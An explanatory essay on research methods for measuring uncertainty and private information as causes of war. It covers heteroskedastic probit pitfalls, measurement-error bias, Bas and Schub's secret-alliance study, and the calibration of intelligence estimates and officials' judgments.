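Some uncertainty about a state's strength comes from not knowing whether its allies will fight. Challengers should find this easier to predict when the allies are democracies, because democratic governments debate wars in public and their oppositions can object. A researcher might therefore count a state's democratic allies and treat a higher number as a sign that challengers are better informed.

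But such allies may also be more likely to help. In the earlier example, A makes a risky demand only if it thinks there is more than a 40 percent chance that B is weak. Suppose B is strong if its ally will fight and weak if the ally won't, and B knows which. If A thinks the two are equally likely, it makes the risky demand and faces a 50 percent risk of war. If public debate revealed the ally's decision, A would choose the right demand in each case and there would be no war.

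Now suppose that the debate reveals nothing, but that A thinks a democratic ally has a 65 percent chance of fighting instead of 50 percent. A is almost as uncertain as before, but the chance that B is weak has fallen to 35 percent, so A makes the safe demand and there is again no war. A finding of fewer disputes among states with democratic allies would fit both explanations. Comparing states whose allies are equally strong and equally reliable, but differ in how openly they make decisions, might separate the two.

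### Estimating uncertainty from behaviour

Researchers can also try to infer uncertainty from the pattern of conflicts. If some pairs of states are harder to predict than others, perhaps their behaviour varies more around what their known characteristics would suggest. The usual tool is a heteroskedastic probit, a statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes in which the size of the random part can differ between cases. Keele and Park (2006) explain in *Difficult Choices* that Alvarez and Brehm (1995) introduced it to political science to study people who were torn about abortion. Reed cited Alvarez and Brehm's article, and the method suits his argument that parity affects how much the challenger knows.

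An ordinary probit gives each pair of states a score, *xβ*, that depends on characteristics such as distance or type of government. It then adds random error, and a dispute occurs if the total is above zero. The probability is Φ(*xβ*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The heteroskedastic version is

Pr(dispute) = Φ(*xβ* / *σ*), with *σ* = exp(*zγ*).

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the error, and *z* contains the variables that should affect uncertainty, such as parity. If the coefficient *γ* on parity is positive, behaviour is less predictable between equally powerful rivals.

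The data record only whether a dispute occurred, and the probability of a dispute depends on the ratio *xβ*/*σ*. If a pair has a score (*xβ*) of −2 and *σ* is 1, that probability is Φ(−2), or about 2 percent. If parity doubles *σ*, the probability rises to Φ(−1), or about 16 percent. It would rise by the same amount if *σ* stayed at 1 and parity raised the score to −1. The first change would be evidence of greater uncertainty and the second of a greater tendency to fight, but no amount of data can distinguish them. Keele and Park point out that the model is mathematically identical to one with a constant *σ* and a more complicated formula for the score.

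A researcher who uses this model to measure uncertainty must therefore assume that the formula for the score is right and that parity belongs in the formula for *σ*. These assumptions matter especially in studies of conflict because disputes are rare, so nearly all pairs have negative scores, and for these pairs a larger *σ* always means more disputes. A finding that parity increases the variance may then show little more than that evenly matched pairs fight more often.

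The variance also includes the effects of everything the researcher left out, whether or not the governments knew about it. Two governments might both know all about a border incident that is missing from the data. Their behaviour would then look unpredictable to the researcher even if neither had private information.

Keele and Park also tested the method on simulated data, for which the true values were known. They ran 1,000 simulations of 1,000 cases each. Even with the correct variables, the 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only 82 to 86 percent of the time. Keele and Park then replaced one variable with a closely correlated proxy. The table gives the amount by which the estimated coefficients were too small.

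| Correlation between proxy and true variable | Ordinary probit | Heteroskedastic probit, proxy in the score | Heteroskedastic probit, proxy in the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8–19% | 61–70% | 19–36% |
| 0.70 | 19–44% | 70–80% | 42–60% |

When a proxy had a correlation of 0.90 with the true variable, far higher than researchers can expect from a proxy for secrets, errors in the score did more damage than errors in the variance. Errors in the score also affected the coefficients of variables measured without error. A poor measure of something else, such as national power, could therefore distort a study's findings about uncertainty. When the imperfect proxy was in the variance, the supposed 95 percent intervals contained the true value at most 37 percent of the time, so the results looked much more certain than they were.

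The problem also appeared in real data. Keele and Park recalculated the uncertainty of Alvarez and Brehm's estimates by bootstrapping, or re-estimating the model on many random resamples of the data. The main measure of conflicting values was then statistically significant for only three of the seven questions about abortion, down from five.

A different approach is to model the causes of war separately. Alam's *Uncertainty and International Conflict* describes a project that treats the start of a conflict as the result of two processes, one producing information problems and the other commitment problems. Researchers cannot observe either process directly, only whether a conflict began, which statisticians call partial observability. Nieman's *Statistical Analysis of Strategic Interaction with Unobserved Player Actions* (2017) develops a related method because the usual models of strategic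 behaviour require data on the outcome of every stage, which researchers often lack.

Alam's approach could in principle estimate how much of the risk of war comes from uncertainty, which parity cannot do. Suppose that an information problem or a commitment problem is enough on its own to start a war, and that 10 percent of disputes become wars. Information problems might be present in 10 percent of disputes and commitment problems in none, or the other way round. If the two are independent, each might also be present in about 5 percent. Because the overall rate is the same in all three cases, the researcher needs at least one variable that affects one process and not the other to choose between them, and has to justify that exclusion from theory. If parity were included only in the information process, for example, a war caused by one state overtaking another, which is a commitment problem,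 could be wrongly counted as evidence of uncertainty.

The researcher also needs to specify how the two problems are related. If each is present in 10 percent of disputes and they are independent, the war rate is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19 percent. If they always occur together, the rate is 10 percent. Alam's project uses copulas, functions that combine two probability distributions into a joint one. With a copula, the researcher can estimate the relationship instead of assuming independence, but different families of copula allow different kinds of relationship, so the choice of family is another assumption.

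### What measurement error does to the result

Even a proxy with no other connection to war will usually make the effect of uncertainty look too small. Suppose the true amount of private information has a variance of 1 and the proxy adds random noise with a variance of 1.5. Only 1/(1 + 1.5), or 40 percent, of the variation in the proxy then reflects private information, and a linear estimate of the effect shrinks to 40 percent of its true size. If one more unit of private information really raised the risk of a dispute by 10 percentage points, the researcher would find an increase of only 4. The researcher would also need about two and a half times as many cases to detect the effect as with a perfect measure.

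Adding control variables can shrink the estimate further. Suppose distance explains half of the variation in private information but none of the noise. Once the researcher controls for distance, the remaining variance in private information is 0.5 and the noise variance is still 1.5, so the estimate shrinks to 0.5/(0.5 + 1.5), or 25 percent of the true effect. Controlling for distance may still be necessary, but a weak result afterwards does not show that distance was the real cause.

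Random noise cannot reverse the sign of a linear estimate on average, but a proxy that has its own effect on war can. The following table keeps the noise at 1.5 and omits the control for distance. All figures are percentage points of risk per additional unit.

| True effect of private information | Proxy's own effect on war | What the researcher finds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | −6 | −2 |
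| 10 | 6 | 10 |
| 0 | 6 | 6 |

The second row could describe parity if parity makes governments cautious, and the last two could describe parity if equals fight because one is overtaking the other. In the third row, the two errors happen to cancel, so the estimate is correct. *Strategy Under Uncertainty*, a preprint from December 2024, models uncertainty and costs as separate mechanisms but finds that they also interact. A proxy that is related to the costs of war may therefore be biased differently when those costs are low than when they are high.

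The noise may not be random either. States that are good at hiding their strength may also be good at hiding that they have secrets at all. If the proxy depends on visible signs of secrecy, the states that keep their secrets best will receive some of the lowest scores, and the simple 40 percent rule will be too optimistic.

### Checking a new proxy

A reader could check a new proxy for private information, such as a state's refusal to let foreign officers watch its military exercises, in the following ways.

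- Work out which secret it concerns. Exercises show how well an army fights, so closing them may hide capability, but they say little about how much the government is willing to lose.
- Check whether it would also rise when both sides are equally ignorant. An untested weapon makes a war harder to predict without giving either side a secret. Closed exercises do better here, because the host learns something that its rival does not.
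- Look for other reasons why it might go with war. States probably stop inviting a rival's officers when relations get worse, so closed exercises could be a result of hostility.
- Compare it with better evidence where some exists. Old intelligence files might show whether rivals made larger mistakes about states with closed exercises. If the correlation between the proxy and the true amount of private information were 0.5, a simple linear estimate would keep only a quarter of the true effect.
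- See whether the result depends on the statistical model. If closed exercises appear to increase the variance in a heteroskedastic probit, the researcher should also report what happens when they affect the score instead.
- Look for a pattern that the other explanations would not produce. If the state fights a war against a third country, its rival can see how good its army is. Closed exercises should then matter less than before, even if the two states are just as hostile.

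## Measuring hidden strength directly: the example of secret alliances

When a state's secrets come out, researchers can measure what it was hiding instead of using a proxy. Bas and Schub did this with secret alliances in *Mutual Optimism as a Cause of Conflict* (2016). In an earlier study, they had found that uncertainty about who would win makes states more peaceful. In this one, they tested whether two states are more likely to clash when one has an ally that the other doesn't know about.

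### Why secret alliances suit the purpose

A secret ally is a hidden capability because it adds to a state's power to win and the opponent doesn't know about it. A researcher can learn from the treaty who the ally was and when the commitment began, and can take the ally's strength from the Correlates of War index. The researcher can therefore estimate how much strength a state was hiding in a given year, which is not possible from parity of power.

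The treaties come from the Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions (ATOP) project, which Leeds, Ritter and colleagues (2002) introduced in *Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions, 1815-1944*. Version 5.1 covers alliances signed between 1815 and 2018, according to QoG, a University of Gothenburg database on government. ATOP also records whether members kept a treaty secret.

Bas and Schub counted 36 secret alliances signed between 1815 and 1956 that included a defensive or offensive obligation. QoG defines a *Defensive Obligation* as a promise to fight if someone attacks an ally's territory or sovereignty, and an *Offensive Obligation* as a promise to fight in any other circumstances.

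This count leaves out secret promises to stay neutral, which can also matter. Under the Reinsurance Treaty of 1887, Germany and Russia each agreed to stay neutral if the other fought a third great power, unless Germany attacked France or Russia attacked Austria-Hungary. Only a few officials knew about the treaty. If France had attacked Germany hoping for Russian help, it would have misjudged its chances, even though Russia had not promised to fight for Germany.

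### Working out each side's chances

Bas and Schub assumed that a state's chance of winning equals its side's share of the two sides' combined strength. Suppose A and B each have a strength of 10, and A has a secret ally with a strength of 5. A expects to win with probability 15/25 = 0.60. B doesn't know about the ally, so it puts its chance at 10/20 = 0.50. The two estimates add up to 1.10, which is mutual optimism because the sum is greater than 1.

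B might still suspect that A has secret allies. Bas and Schub therefore gave each unaligned state a 2.8 percent chance of being secretly allied to the opponent. A's estimate becomes

*S*<sub>A</sub> / (*S*<sub>A</sub> + *P*<sub>B</sub> + 0.028 × *U*<sub>A</sub>).

Here *S*<sub>A</sub> is the strength of A and all its allies, including secret ones, and *P*<sub>B</sub> is the strength of B and its public allies. *U*<sub>A</sub> is the strength of the states that A believes are unaligned. The formula for B is the same with A and B swapped. A cannot count an ally that is also allied to B.

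Suppose the rest of the world has a strength of 35, including A's secret ally. A counts only 30 as unaligned, but B counts all 35. A's estimate is 15 / (15 + 10 + 0.84) = 0.58 and B's is 10 / (10 + 10 + 0.98) = 0.48, so the sum falls from 1.10 to about 1.06. The table compares this case with others.

| Secret allies | A's estimate | B's estimate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.95 |
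| A has one of strength 5 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 1.06 |
| A has one of strength 5, but B has found out | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.97 |
| A and B each have one of strength 5 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1.16 |

The two sides are evenly matched in both the top and bottom rows, so a measure based on their true relative strength would give both rows the same value. Only the amount of private information differs, and the sum rises from 0.95 to 1.16.

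When there are no secret allies, the sum is slightly below one because each side allows for opponents that don't exist. A secret ally therefore creates mutual optimism only if it is stronger than the opponent has allowed for. In this example, the ally needs a strength of about 2, or a fifth of A's strength.

The formula also counts an ally's full strength, as if the ally were certain to fight. Italy, for example, stayed neutral in 1914 when its allies Germany and Austria-Hungary went to war, and later joined the other side. Earlier evidence suggested that allies joined each other in war only about 25 percent of the time. Leeds, Mitchell and Long re-examined this figure in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* by considering what each treaty promised. If 25 percent were right, and both governments discounted secret allies accordingly, the sum in the second row would be only 1.02.

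### What the test found

Bas and Schub applied the formula to 24,886 dyad-years from 1816 to 1923 and checked whether the two states in each dyad began a militarized dispute. In the working paper, the predicted probability of a dispute was 2.7 percent a year without mutual optimism. Mutual optimism raised it by 1.6 percentage points, with a 90 percent interval from 0.8 to 2.5. Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War* reports the same main result for the published article, an increase from 2.7 to 4.3 percent.

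These estimates control for the two states' relative power, how close they are, their types of government and any existing alliances. If the errors are roughly normal, a 95 percent interval would run from about 0.6 to 2.6 and exclude zero. The increase is large compared with the starting rate, but amounts to only one extra dispute in about 60 years for a pair of states that stayed mutually optimistic. Most militarized disputes also stop well short of war.

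The number of dyad-years makes the evidence look more extensive than it is. If a treaty lasts ten years and its two members each have 20 possible rivals, that one treaty can affect 400 dyad-years. The test depends on at most 36 treaties, and even these may not be independent. *Secrecy among Friends* argues that a state that keeps one alliance secret tends to keep its later alliances secret. A few secretive governments could therefore account for much of the result, and an interval calculated as if every dyad-year were independent would be too narrow.

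Bas and Schub also tested the sum of the two estimates as a continuous measure and got a weaker result. When the sum rose from 0.8 to 1.3, a very large change in optimism, the probability of a dispute rose only from 2.6 to 3.1 percent. In the simple version of the example, without the 2.8 percent allowance, A would need a secret ally three times as strong as itself to bring the sum to 1.3.

One possible reason is that the sum depends on the states' strength as well as their secrets. If A and B each had a strength of 2 instead of 10, and neither had a secret ally, the sum would be 0.80 instead of 0.95. Small states have more to fear from an opponent's possible allies, so the formula gives them lower estimates. Part of the variation in the continuous measure therefore comes from differences in the states' size.

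A less favourable explanation is that states with secret allies had more disputes for some other reason. Disputes would then depend on whether a state had a secret ally, but not on how strong the ally was. The results are closer to this pattern than they would be if mutual optimism were the whole explanation. They could also reflect errors in the capability index, which is less reliable evidence of an ally's strength than a treaty is of the ally's existence.

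### The Bosnian crisis

Bas and Schub illustrated their argument with the Bosnian crisis of 1908–09. Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia and Herzegovina, formally Ottoman territory that it had administered for thirty years. Serbia mobilized its army and demanded either a reversal or compensation. In Bas and Schub's account, as Chicago Policy Review describes it, Serbia expected Russian support and did not know about Austria-Hungary's secret alliance with Germany. The two sides' different expectations about Germany made the crisis worse.

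Germany eventually warned Russia that it risked war, Russia backed down, and the crisis ended peacefully. This fits the theory, because the warning removed much of the uncertainty about what Germany would do. But Germany and Austria-Hungary had signed their alliance in 1879 and published its text in 1888, so it was no longer a secret. The annexation also surprised German officials, who decided how firmly to support it only afterwards. Serbia and Russia may therefore have known about the alliance but misjudged Germany's resolve.

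### Whether secret allies caused the disputes

Governments may sign a secret alliance because they are planning to attack, a problem that experimenters can avoid in a laboratory by assigning secrets at random. In April 1866, Italy secretly agreed to join Prussia if Prussia went to war with Austria within three months, and the war began in June. If Prussia had already decided to fight, a secret alliance and a war would appear together in the data even if Austria's ignorance of the alliance had no effect on the decision to fight.

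Bas and Schub tested this explanation by dropping states that had recently signed a secret alliance, since a government that wants an ally for a planned attack will probably attack soon after signing. If such plans were behind the result, it should have disappeared, but it did not. The test may even be too strict, because rivals have had more time to find out about older alliances. However, it cannot rule out a slower version of the explanation, in which a government signs an alliance to prepare for years of expected hostility.

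The result also held when Bas and Schub counted only defensive alliances. A defensive ally has not promised to help a state that attacks first, but a government planning to attack one neighbour may still want protection against another. Defensive alliances create a problem for the formula, because if A starts the war, its ally has no obligation to fight and B was right not to count it. The theory applies better when B puts pressure on A without realizing that attacking A would bring in its ally. If the theory is right, the side that did not know about a defensive alliance should therefore start an unusually large share of these disputes.

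Bas and Schub then separated alliances aimed at the opponent from those aimed at someone else. If plans to attack explained the result, the effect should have been larger for alliances aimed at the opponent, but it was larger for the others. This is good evidence that planned attacks don't explain everything, but it also fits poorly with Bas and Schub's own explanation, because an ally that has promised to fight only against C should not add much to A's chance of defeating B.

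The alliance might still help A against B indirectly. If the ally protects A's border with C, A can move its own troops to face B, and B won't expect so many. This would be private information about capability, although the formula would measure it badly. Alternatively, the governments that signed secret alliances may have been unusually active abroad and had more disputes with everyone. The test by target cannot distinguish these possibilities.

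It is also unclear why a state with a secret ally takes more risks. In the theory, B refuses terms that it would otherwise accept because it doesn't know about the ally. But an ally might make A more aggressive even if B knew about it, for example because the ally would share the burden of the war. Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2013), in *Inducing Deterrence through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts*, ask whether alliances can embolden their members so much that those members become less secure.

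Comparing secret allies with public allies of similar strength could help isolate the effect of secrecy. If a public ally raised the risk of a dispute by 1 point and a secret one by 1.6, secrecy would account for at most 0.6 points of the increase. However, a public alliance can also deter B, which may partly cancel out its emboldening effect. Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay argue that an ally's greater willingness to fight can help its partners avoid conflict. The 0.6-point difference would then combine the effect of secrecy with the loss of deterrence, and the two are hard to separate because B cannot fear an ally it doesn't know about.

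*The logic of secret alliances* (Bils and Smith 2025) uses a formal model to explain why states might hide an alliance that could deter an attacker. In the model, a public alliance also reveals whose side a state is on. If B regards C as friendly and C publicly allies with A, B learns that C is an adversary. A and C may prefer to give up some deterrence to keep B from learning this. Secret alliances appear in the model when states are very uncertain about each other's interests.

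If Bils and Smith are right, governments can have good reasons to keep alliances secret without planning to attack. Secret alliances would then be most common in the periods and regions where states were least sure who their friends were, and this uncertainty could itself cause disputes. The effect that Bas and Schub attribute to hidden capability might therefore partly be an effect of hidden interests. Comparing pairs of states from the same region and decade would reduce this problem. Comparing secret alliances with public ones would not, because Bils and Smith also found that secret alliances weaken the deterrent effect of public ones that exist at the same time.

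### When researchers can use this method

Researchers can measure secret alliances only if the alliances eventually become public, preferably for reasons unrelated to conflict. Chicago Policy Review notes that the alliance data omit undiscovered secret alliances, so the effect may be larger than it appears. This error is probably small. If one in ten of the dyad-years without apparent mutual optimism actually had it, the true difference would be about 1.8 points instead of 1.6.

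The opposite error, overstating the effect of secret allies, could be more serious. Wars bring down governments, and new governments sometimes publish their predecessors' secrets, as the Bolsheviks did in 1917. Historians also investigate conflicts more closely than peaceful years. Suppose that secret allies have no effect, so that 27 out of every 1,000 dyad-years with a secret ally include a dispute, the same rate as for other pairs. If historians find the secret ally in all 27 of these but in only 600 of the 973 peaceful ones, the data will show 27 disputes in 627 dyad-years, or 4.3 percent, which is exactly the published result. This example is extreme, because discovering one treaty reveals an ally in peaceful years as well as in years with disputes, but a researcher should still ask how each secret came to light.

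The researcher also needs to know when the secret began and when the rival learned of it. The treaty's date usually shows when it began, but a leak may leave no record. If B's spies found the treaty after two years and the researcher counted ten years of secrecy, eight years would be wrongly counted as secret, and the estimated effect would be too small.

Finally, the secrets must be comparable from one case to another, and even alliances are not always. In July 1905, the German and Russian emperors secretly signed a defence treaty at Björkö, but their governments soon abandoned it and it never took effect. Adding Russia's strength to Germany's for that year would greatly exaggerate Germany's hidden strength. Most other military secrets are harder still to compare. For example, the capability index cannot count the decade of training that Japan's rivals underestimated in 1904, even though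 historians know about it.

These conditions limit the method mostly to the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Secret alliances were normal before the First World War, but Bils and Smith describe them as almost nonexistent by the Cold War. They attribute the change to the world's division into two blocs, which made it clearer who was on whose side, and to nuclear weapons, which made public alliances better deterrents. Bas and Schub's estimate comes from a period with several great powers and no nuclear weapons, so the effect of hidden strength could be different today.

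Even for that period, the treaties show only what A was hiding. The 2.8 percent is an assumption about what B suspected, and it is the same for every unaligned state. If B thought A's secret ally had a 50 percent chance of fighting, the sum in the example would fall from 1.06 to 1.01, and the mutual optimism would almost disappear. To find out what B's government suspected, a researcher would need to read what its officials wrote at the time.

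## Measuring what governments believed about their rivals

Researchers study what a government believed about its rivals by reading its intelligence reports, memos to leaders and minutes of meetings. The method could also work on AI companies' internal documents, if researchers could obtain them.

### Error, uncertainty and overconfidence

Researchers first collect estimates that officials wrote before the event, because memoirs mix what people believed with what they learned later. From each estimate, they record the value officials thought most likely and how sure the officials were of it. They then compare both with the rival's actual capabilities on the date of the estimate, since the rival may have rearmed afterwards. Evidence of those capabilities often comes from the rival's own archives.

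Suppose that B has 1,000 combat aircraft and that A's analysts might have written any of these three estimates:

| Best guess | Range that the analysts were 90 percent sure of | Error in the best guess | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 1,350 to 1,450 | 400 | 100 |
| 1,400 | 900 to 1,900 | 400 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 500 to 1,500 | 0 | 1,000 |

The first two estimates are wrong by the same amount, but only the second allows for the true number. The second and third are equally uncertain, but only the third has the correct best guess. A study would have to record both error and uncertainty to distinguish all three.

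Overconfidence means being more certain than the evidence justifies. The first estimate looks overconfident, but one miss does not prove it, because well-calibrated 90 percent ranges should still miss the truth one time in ten. If 40 out of 100 of the analysts' 90 percent ranges missed, the ranges were clearly too narrow. Analysts can also be overconfident without being optimistic. In the first row, A's analysts seem overconfident, yet they think B is stronger than it is, which should make A more pessimistic about a war.

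Researchers cannot look up a state's true chance of winning a war the way they can eventually count its aircraft. Friedman (2025) points out in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* that a general who gives himself a 70 percent chance and then loses may have judged badly or just been unlucky. The usual solution is to check whether generals who say 70 percent win about 70 percent of the time. This is difficult because wars are rare and officials seldom write down such numbers.

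### Which states are hard to assess

In *The Determinants of Uncertainty in International Relations*, Kaplow and Gartzke (2021) argued that the validity of military capability assessments depends on both the state being assessed and the wider strategic environment. To test this, they derived new measures of uncertainty from publicly available estimates of national military capabilities.

This approach could support the weaker test that Gartzke proposed in 1999, which is whether pairs of states that face more uncertainty fight more often. If researchers know what makes a state hard to assess, they can identify the more uncertain pairs without waiting for a crisis to produce documents. Public estimates also exist for states that stayed at peace, which researchers need for comparison.

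Public estimates show how hard a state is for outsiders to assess, but its rival may have spies who know more. These estimates can also differ for reasons unrelated to secrecy. *Estimating China's Defense Spending* (2024) criticizes recent high estimates that put China close to overtaking the United States. Some add items from outside the official budget without comparing the same items in both countries. Others apply purchasing power parity, an adjustment for differences in local prices, to kinds of spending where China has no cost advantage.

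Suppose a state spends 60 on wages and 40 on advanced equipment, and that wages there are half the American level while equipment costs the same. An analyst who adjusts only the wages will report 2 × 60 + 40 = 160, and one who adjusts everything will report 200. Both have the same information, so the difference of 40 is not evidence that the state is hiding anything. Estimates can also appear to agree when a state is hiding something, if several institutes repeat the same false official figure.

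### How intelligence reports hide uncertainty

Secret reports are closer to what a government believed, but analysts do not always write down how uncertain they are. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012) examined 379 declassified National Intelligence Estimates from 1964 to 1994, which are formal assessments that the American intelligence agencies prepare together for policymakers. The categories below overlap.

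| What the analysts did | Number of estimates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Examined one possibility without explaining alternatives | 200 | 53% |
| Explicitly considered three or more possibilities | 112 | 30% |
| Discussed several outcomes without indicating their probabilities, even in words | 70 | 18% |
| Used any numerical indication of probability | 16 | 4% |

The last row includes phrases such as "close to even". Only one of the 379, a 1990 estimate on the crisis in the Soviet Union, gave numerical probabilities for more than two outcomes.

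Friedman and Zeckhauser thought that analysts wrote this way because they were trying to eliminate uncertainty instead of describing it. They traced part of the problem to the popular idea that an analyst should have a good "batting average". Suppose that in 2012 an analyst thought there was a 60 percent chance that Bashar al-Assad would still rule Syria at the end of the year, and that her score would be the probability she gave to the actual outcome. If she predicted with certainty that he would stay, her expected score would be 0.6. If she reported 60 and 40 percent, it would be only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, so her best strategy would be to sound certain.

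The Brier score, which researchers commonly use to grade forecasts, removes this incentive. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the analyst believes the probability is 60 percent, she can expect a score of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24 by saying so, compared with 0.4 if she says 100 percent.

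Even when analysts express doubt, it can be hard to tell what they mean. The 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear program distinguished likelihood, the probability that a statement is true, from confidence, the quality of the evidence for it. An analyst can, for example, be highly confident that a coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads. But according to Friedman and Zeckhauser, the analysts used "confidence" 19 times in the main findings to express probability. They had "moderate confidence" that Iran had not restarted its weapons program by mid-2007. Friedman and Zeckhauser asked whether this put the chance of an active program nearer to 20 or to 60 percent. A researcher converting the phrase into a number could therefore record either a fairly reassuring estimate or an alarming one.

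Disagreement between agencies creates a similar difficulty. The 2002 estimate on Iraq opened with 42 paragraphs supporting the view that Iraq was continuing its weapons programs. The dissent on nuclear weapons took up two paragraphs in a box. Someone who recorded only the main judgment would conclude that the American government was nearly sure, although some of its experts were not. In other cases, the agencies agree on a vague statement, which may express more doubt than any one analyst has.

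These habits also affect studies that use software to measure the language of intelligence reports. Irajpanah (2023), in *Power, Uncertainty, and War Duration*, analyzed 188 National Intelligence Estimates and found that analysts expressed at least as much uncertainty about equally powerful adversaries as about unequal ones. This fits Reed's argument that states know least about rivals of equal power. But the analysts also found equal adversaries more threatening, so they may have worded those reports more carefully because more was at stake.

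### How overconfident officials are

Friedman avoided the problem of interpreting old reports by asking officials directly for probabilities. He surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials who were attending advanced courses at four military colleges and schools. They came from more than forty NATO allies and partners, and made 63,130 judgments about whether statements were true, such as the claim that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Most questions had an answer he could check immediately, though some were forecasts.

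The officials were far too certain. Statements they gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true only 57 percent of the time, and those they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time. Even when they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. They were also too certain when they used words instead of numbers, as statements they called "almost certain" were true 68 percent of the time.

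The average Brier score was 0.280. Answering "50 percent" to every question would have earned a better score, 0.250, and 68 percent of officials did worse than that. The statements officials thought more likely were in fact true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of this knowledge. Of the statements they judged 90 percent likely, 57 percent were true, which gives an expected score of 0.57 × 0.1² + 0.43 × 0.9² = 0.35. An official with the same knowledge who said 57 percent each time would have scored about 0.25. Making every judgment less certain would have improved the scores of 96 percent of officials.

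Before the survey, a randomly chosen group of officials spent about two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier participants. Their average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others (lower is better), and 91 percent of the improvement came from greater caution. A warning can therefore reduce overconfidence, although the trained group still did worse than people who answered "50 percent" throughout. Each official took the survey only once, so the experiment could not show whether the effect lasts.

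In another of Friedman's experiments, which bears directly on mutual optimism, two halves of a group of officials judged opposite statements. For example, one half estimated the chance that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two average estimates should add up to 100 percent, but over 280 such pairs of questions they added up to 110 percent on average, because people tended to believe whichever statement they saw.

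This total is the same as in the simple version of the secret alliance example, where A's hidden ally raised the sum of the two sides' estimates to 1.10. If officials in two rival capitals each estimate their own side's chances of winning, the same bias could produce mutual optimism without any secrets. Friedman did not ask about wars between the officials' own countries, so the bias could be larger or smaller in those cases.

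The survey measured quick judgments, and governments usually take more care over intelligence reports. Friedman cites three studies of real reports, which reached different conclusions. Mandel and Barnes found that 1,514 Canadian intelligence forecasts about the Middle East were underconfident. Miller found that 199 American judgments about the spread of nuclear weapons were overconfident at first but improved over time. Stastny and Lehner found both underconfidence and overconfidence in 99 American forecasts. Historians therefore cannot correct old estimates by assuming that every government was as overconfident as the officials in the survey.

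### When certainty leads to war

A government with overconfident leaders may look certain but know no more than one that admits its doubts. In *Are You Certain?*, Schub argues that certainty leads to peace when the evidence justifies it, but that unjustified certainty, which he calls overprecision, can lead to war.

For example, suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100, and war costs each side 10. Given the evidence, A can reasonably think B's chance of winning is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 60 percent, but B knows the true figure. A makes an offer, and B accepts it or fights.

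| What A believes about B's chance of winning | What A offers B | True risk of war |
|---|---|---|
| 40 to 60 percent, as the evidence justifies | 50 | 0% |
| 45 to 55 percent | 45 | 25% |
| Exactly 50 percent | 40 | 50% |

In every row, A is right about B's average strength and is certain that B will accept its offer. In the second row, A offers 45 because it believes that B's chance of winning is at most 55 percent, which would make war worth 45 to B. If B's chance is really 58 percent, war is worth 48 to B, so B fights. If A had had good evidence for the narrower range, B's true chance would have been inside it and the offer of 45 would have prevented war.

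Overprecision can also lower the risk of war. Suppose the evidence justified a range from 35 to 65 percent. An A that believed this range would offer 45 and accept a 33 percent risk of war. An A that believed the range was 40 to 60 percent would offer 50, thinking this safe, and the actual risk would be 17 percent.

Schub tested his argument on 44 crises from the Eisenhower to the Ford administration in which the United States could have used force. He used declassified memos and transcripts to compile about 850 texts, each containing what one person said or wrote during a crisis. The records for each crisis averaged nine speakers and 2,000 words. He scored the texts with a dictionary method, in which software looks for words from a prepared list, in this case words that signal certainty or doubt.

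The method is easy to repeat but crude. One of his documents is a memo that Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, sent to President Nixon in 1969, after North Korea shot down an American aircraft. Laird thought there was "more chance" of American losses in a retaliatory strike than the military's papers indicated. That phrase might be counted as a sign of uncertainty, but Laird could have been quite sure that the risk was higher.

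Schub then found that greater certainty went with peace when the State Department was heavily involved and with conflict when it was not. He found a similar contrast between presidents with and without combat experience. Both differences were statistically significant at the 5 percent level, with controls for factors including military capabilities, distance and type of government. However, 44 crises are few for a test of this kind, and the combat experience comparison covers only five presidents.

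His explanation is that diplomats know how much is unclear about a rival's politics. In a larger study, *Informing the Leader* (2022), Schub analyzed 5,404 statements from 61 crises and found that State Department officials did express more uncertainty than other advisers. They also talked more about politics, such as a rival's resolve and domestic unity, which are usually harder to observe than the size or position of its forces. This somewhat supports Fearon's doubts about how often hidden capability matters, at least for capabilities that aircraft can photograph.

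The larger study also answers the objection to the earlier result that diplomats might prevent wars simply by arguing against them. Schub found that they recommended aggressive policies as often as civilian defense officials did. A harder objection to answer is that a president who has already decided to attack may stop inviting the diplomats, and the advisers who remain will probably sound certain. Schub's 2016 dissertation, *Certainty and War*, showed that the advisers whom presidents sidelined before the Bay of Pigs invasion and the Iraq War had expressed more doubt beforehand. Better advice was therefore available, although this does not show that either president would have followed it.

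If Schub is right, a study that measures only how uncertain leaders sounded can miss a real effect. Suppose that greater certainty lowers the risk of conflict from 40 to 20 percent when diplomats are involved and raises it from 20 to 40 percent when they are not. If the two situations are equally common, the risk averages 30 percent whether leaders are certain or not, so the study would find no effect.

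His findings do not mean that ignorance is harmless. In the dangerous cases, leaders knew too little but did not realize it, so they appear certain in the documents. This differs from Fearon's explanation, in which a rational government knows that it is taking a risk. Some of what the leaders misjudged was also not private information. American officials expected popular uprisings in Cuba in 1961 and stability in Iraq after Saddam Hussein's fall. The Cuban and Iraqi governments could not have known for certain how their people would react, so they were not necessarily keeping a secret.

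### What the records leave out

Researchers can read only the documents that governments release. Schub took most of his texts from *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the official record of American diplomacy. He thought deletions within documents mostly concerned targets and covert sources, and his spot checks suggested the series included most of the relevant presidential papers. But he acknowledged that the Pentagon and the CIA may release documents more slowly. Such delays could be a greater problem for studies of hidden capability, because the missing papers may contain what one side had discovered about the other's forces.

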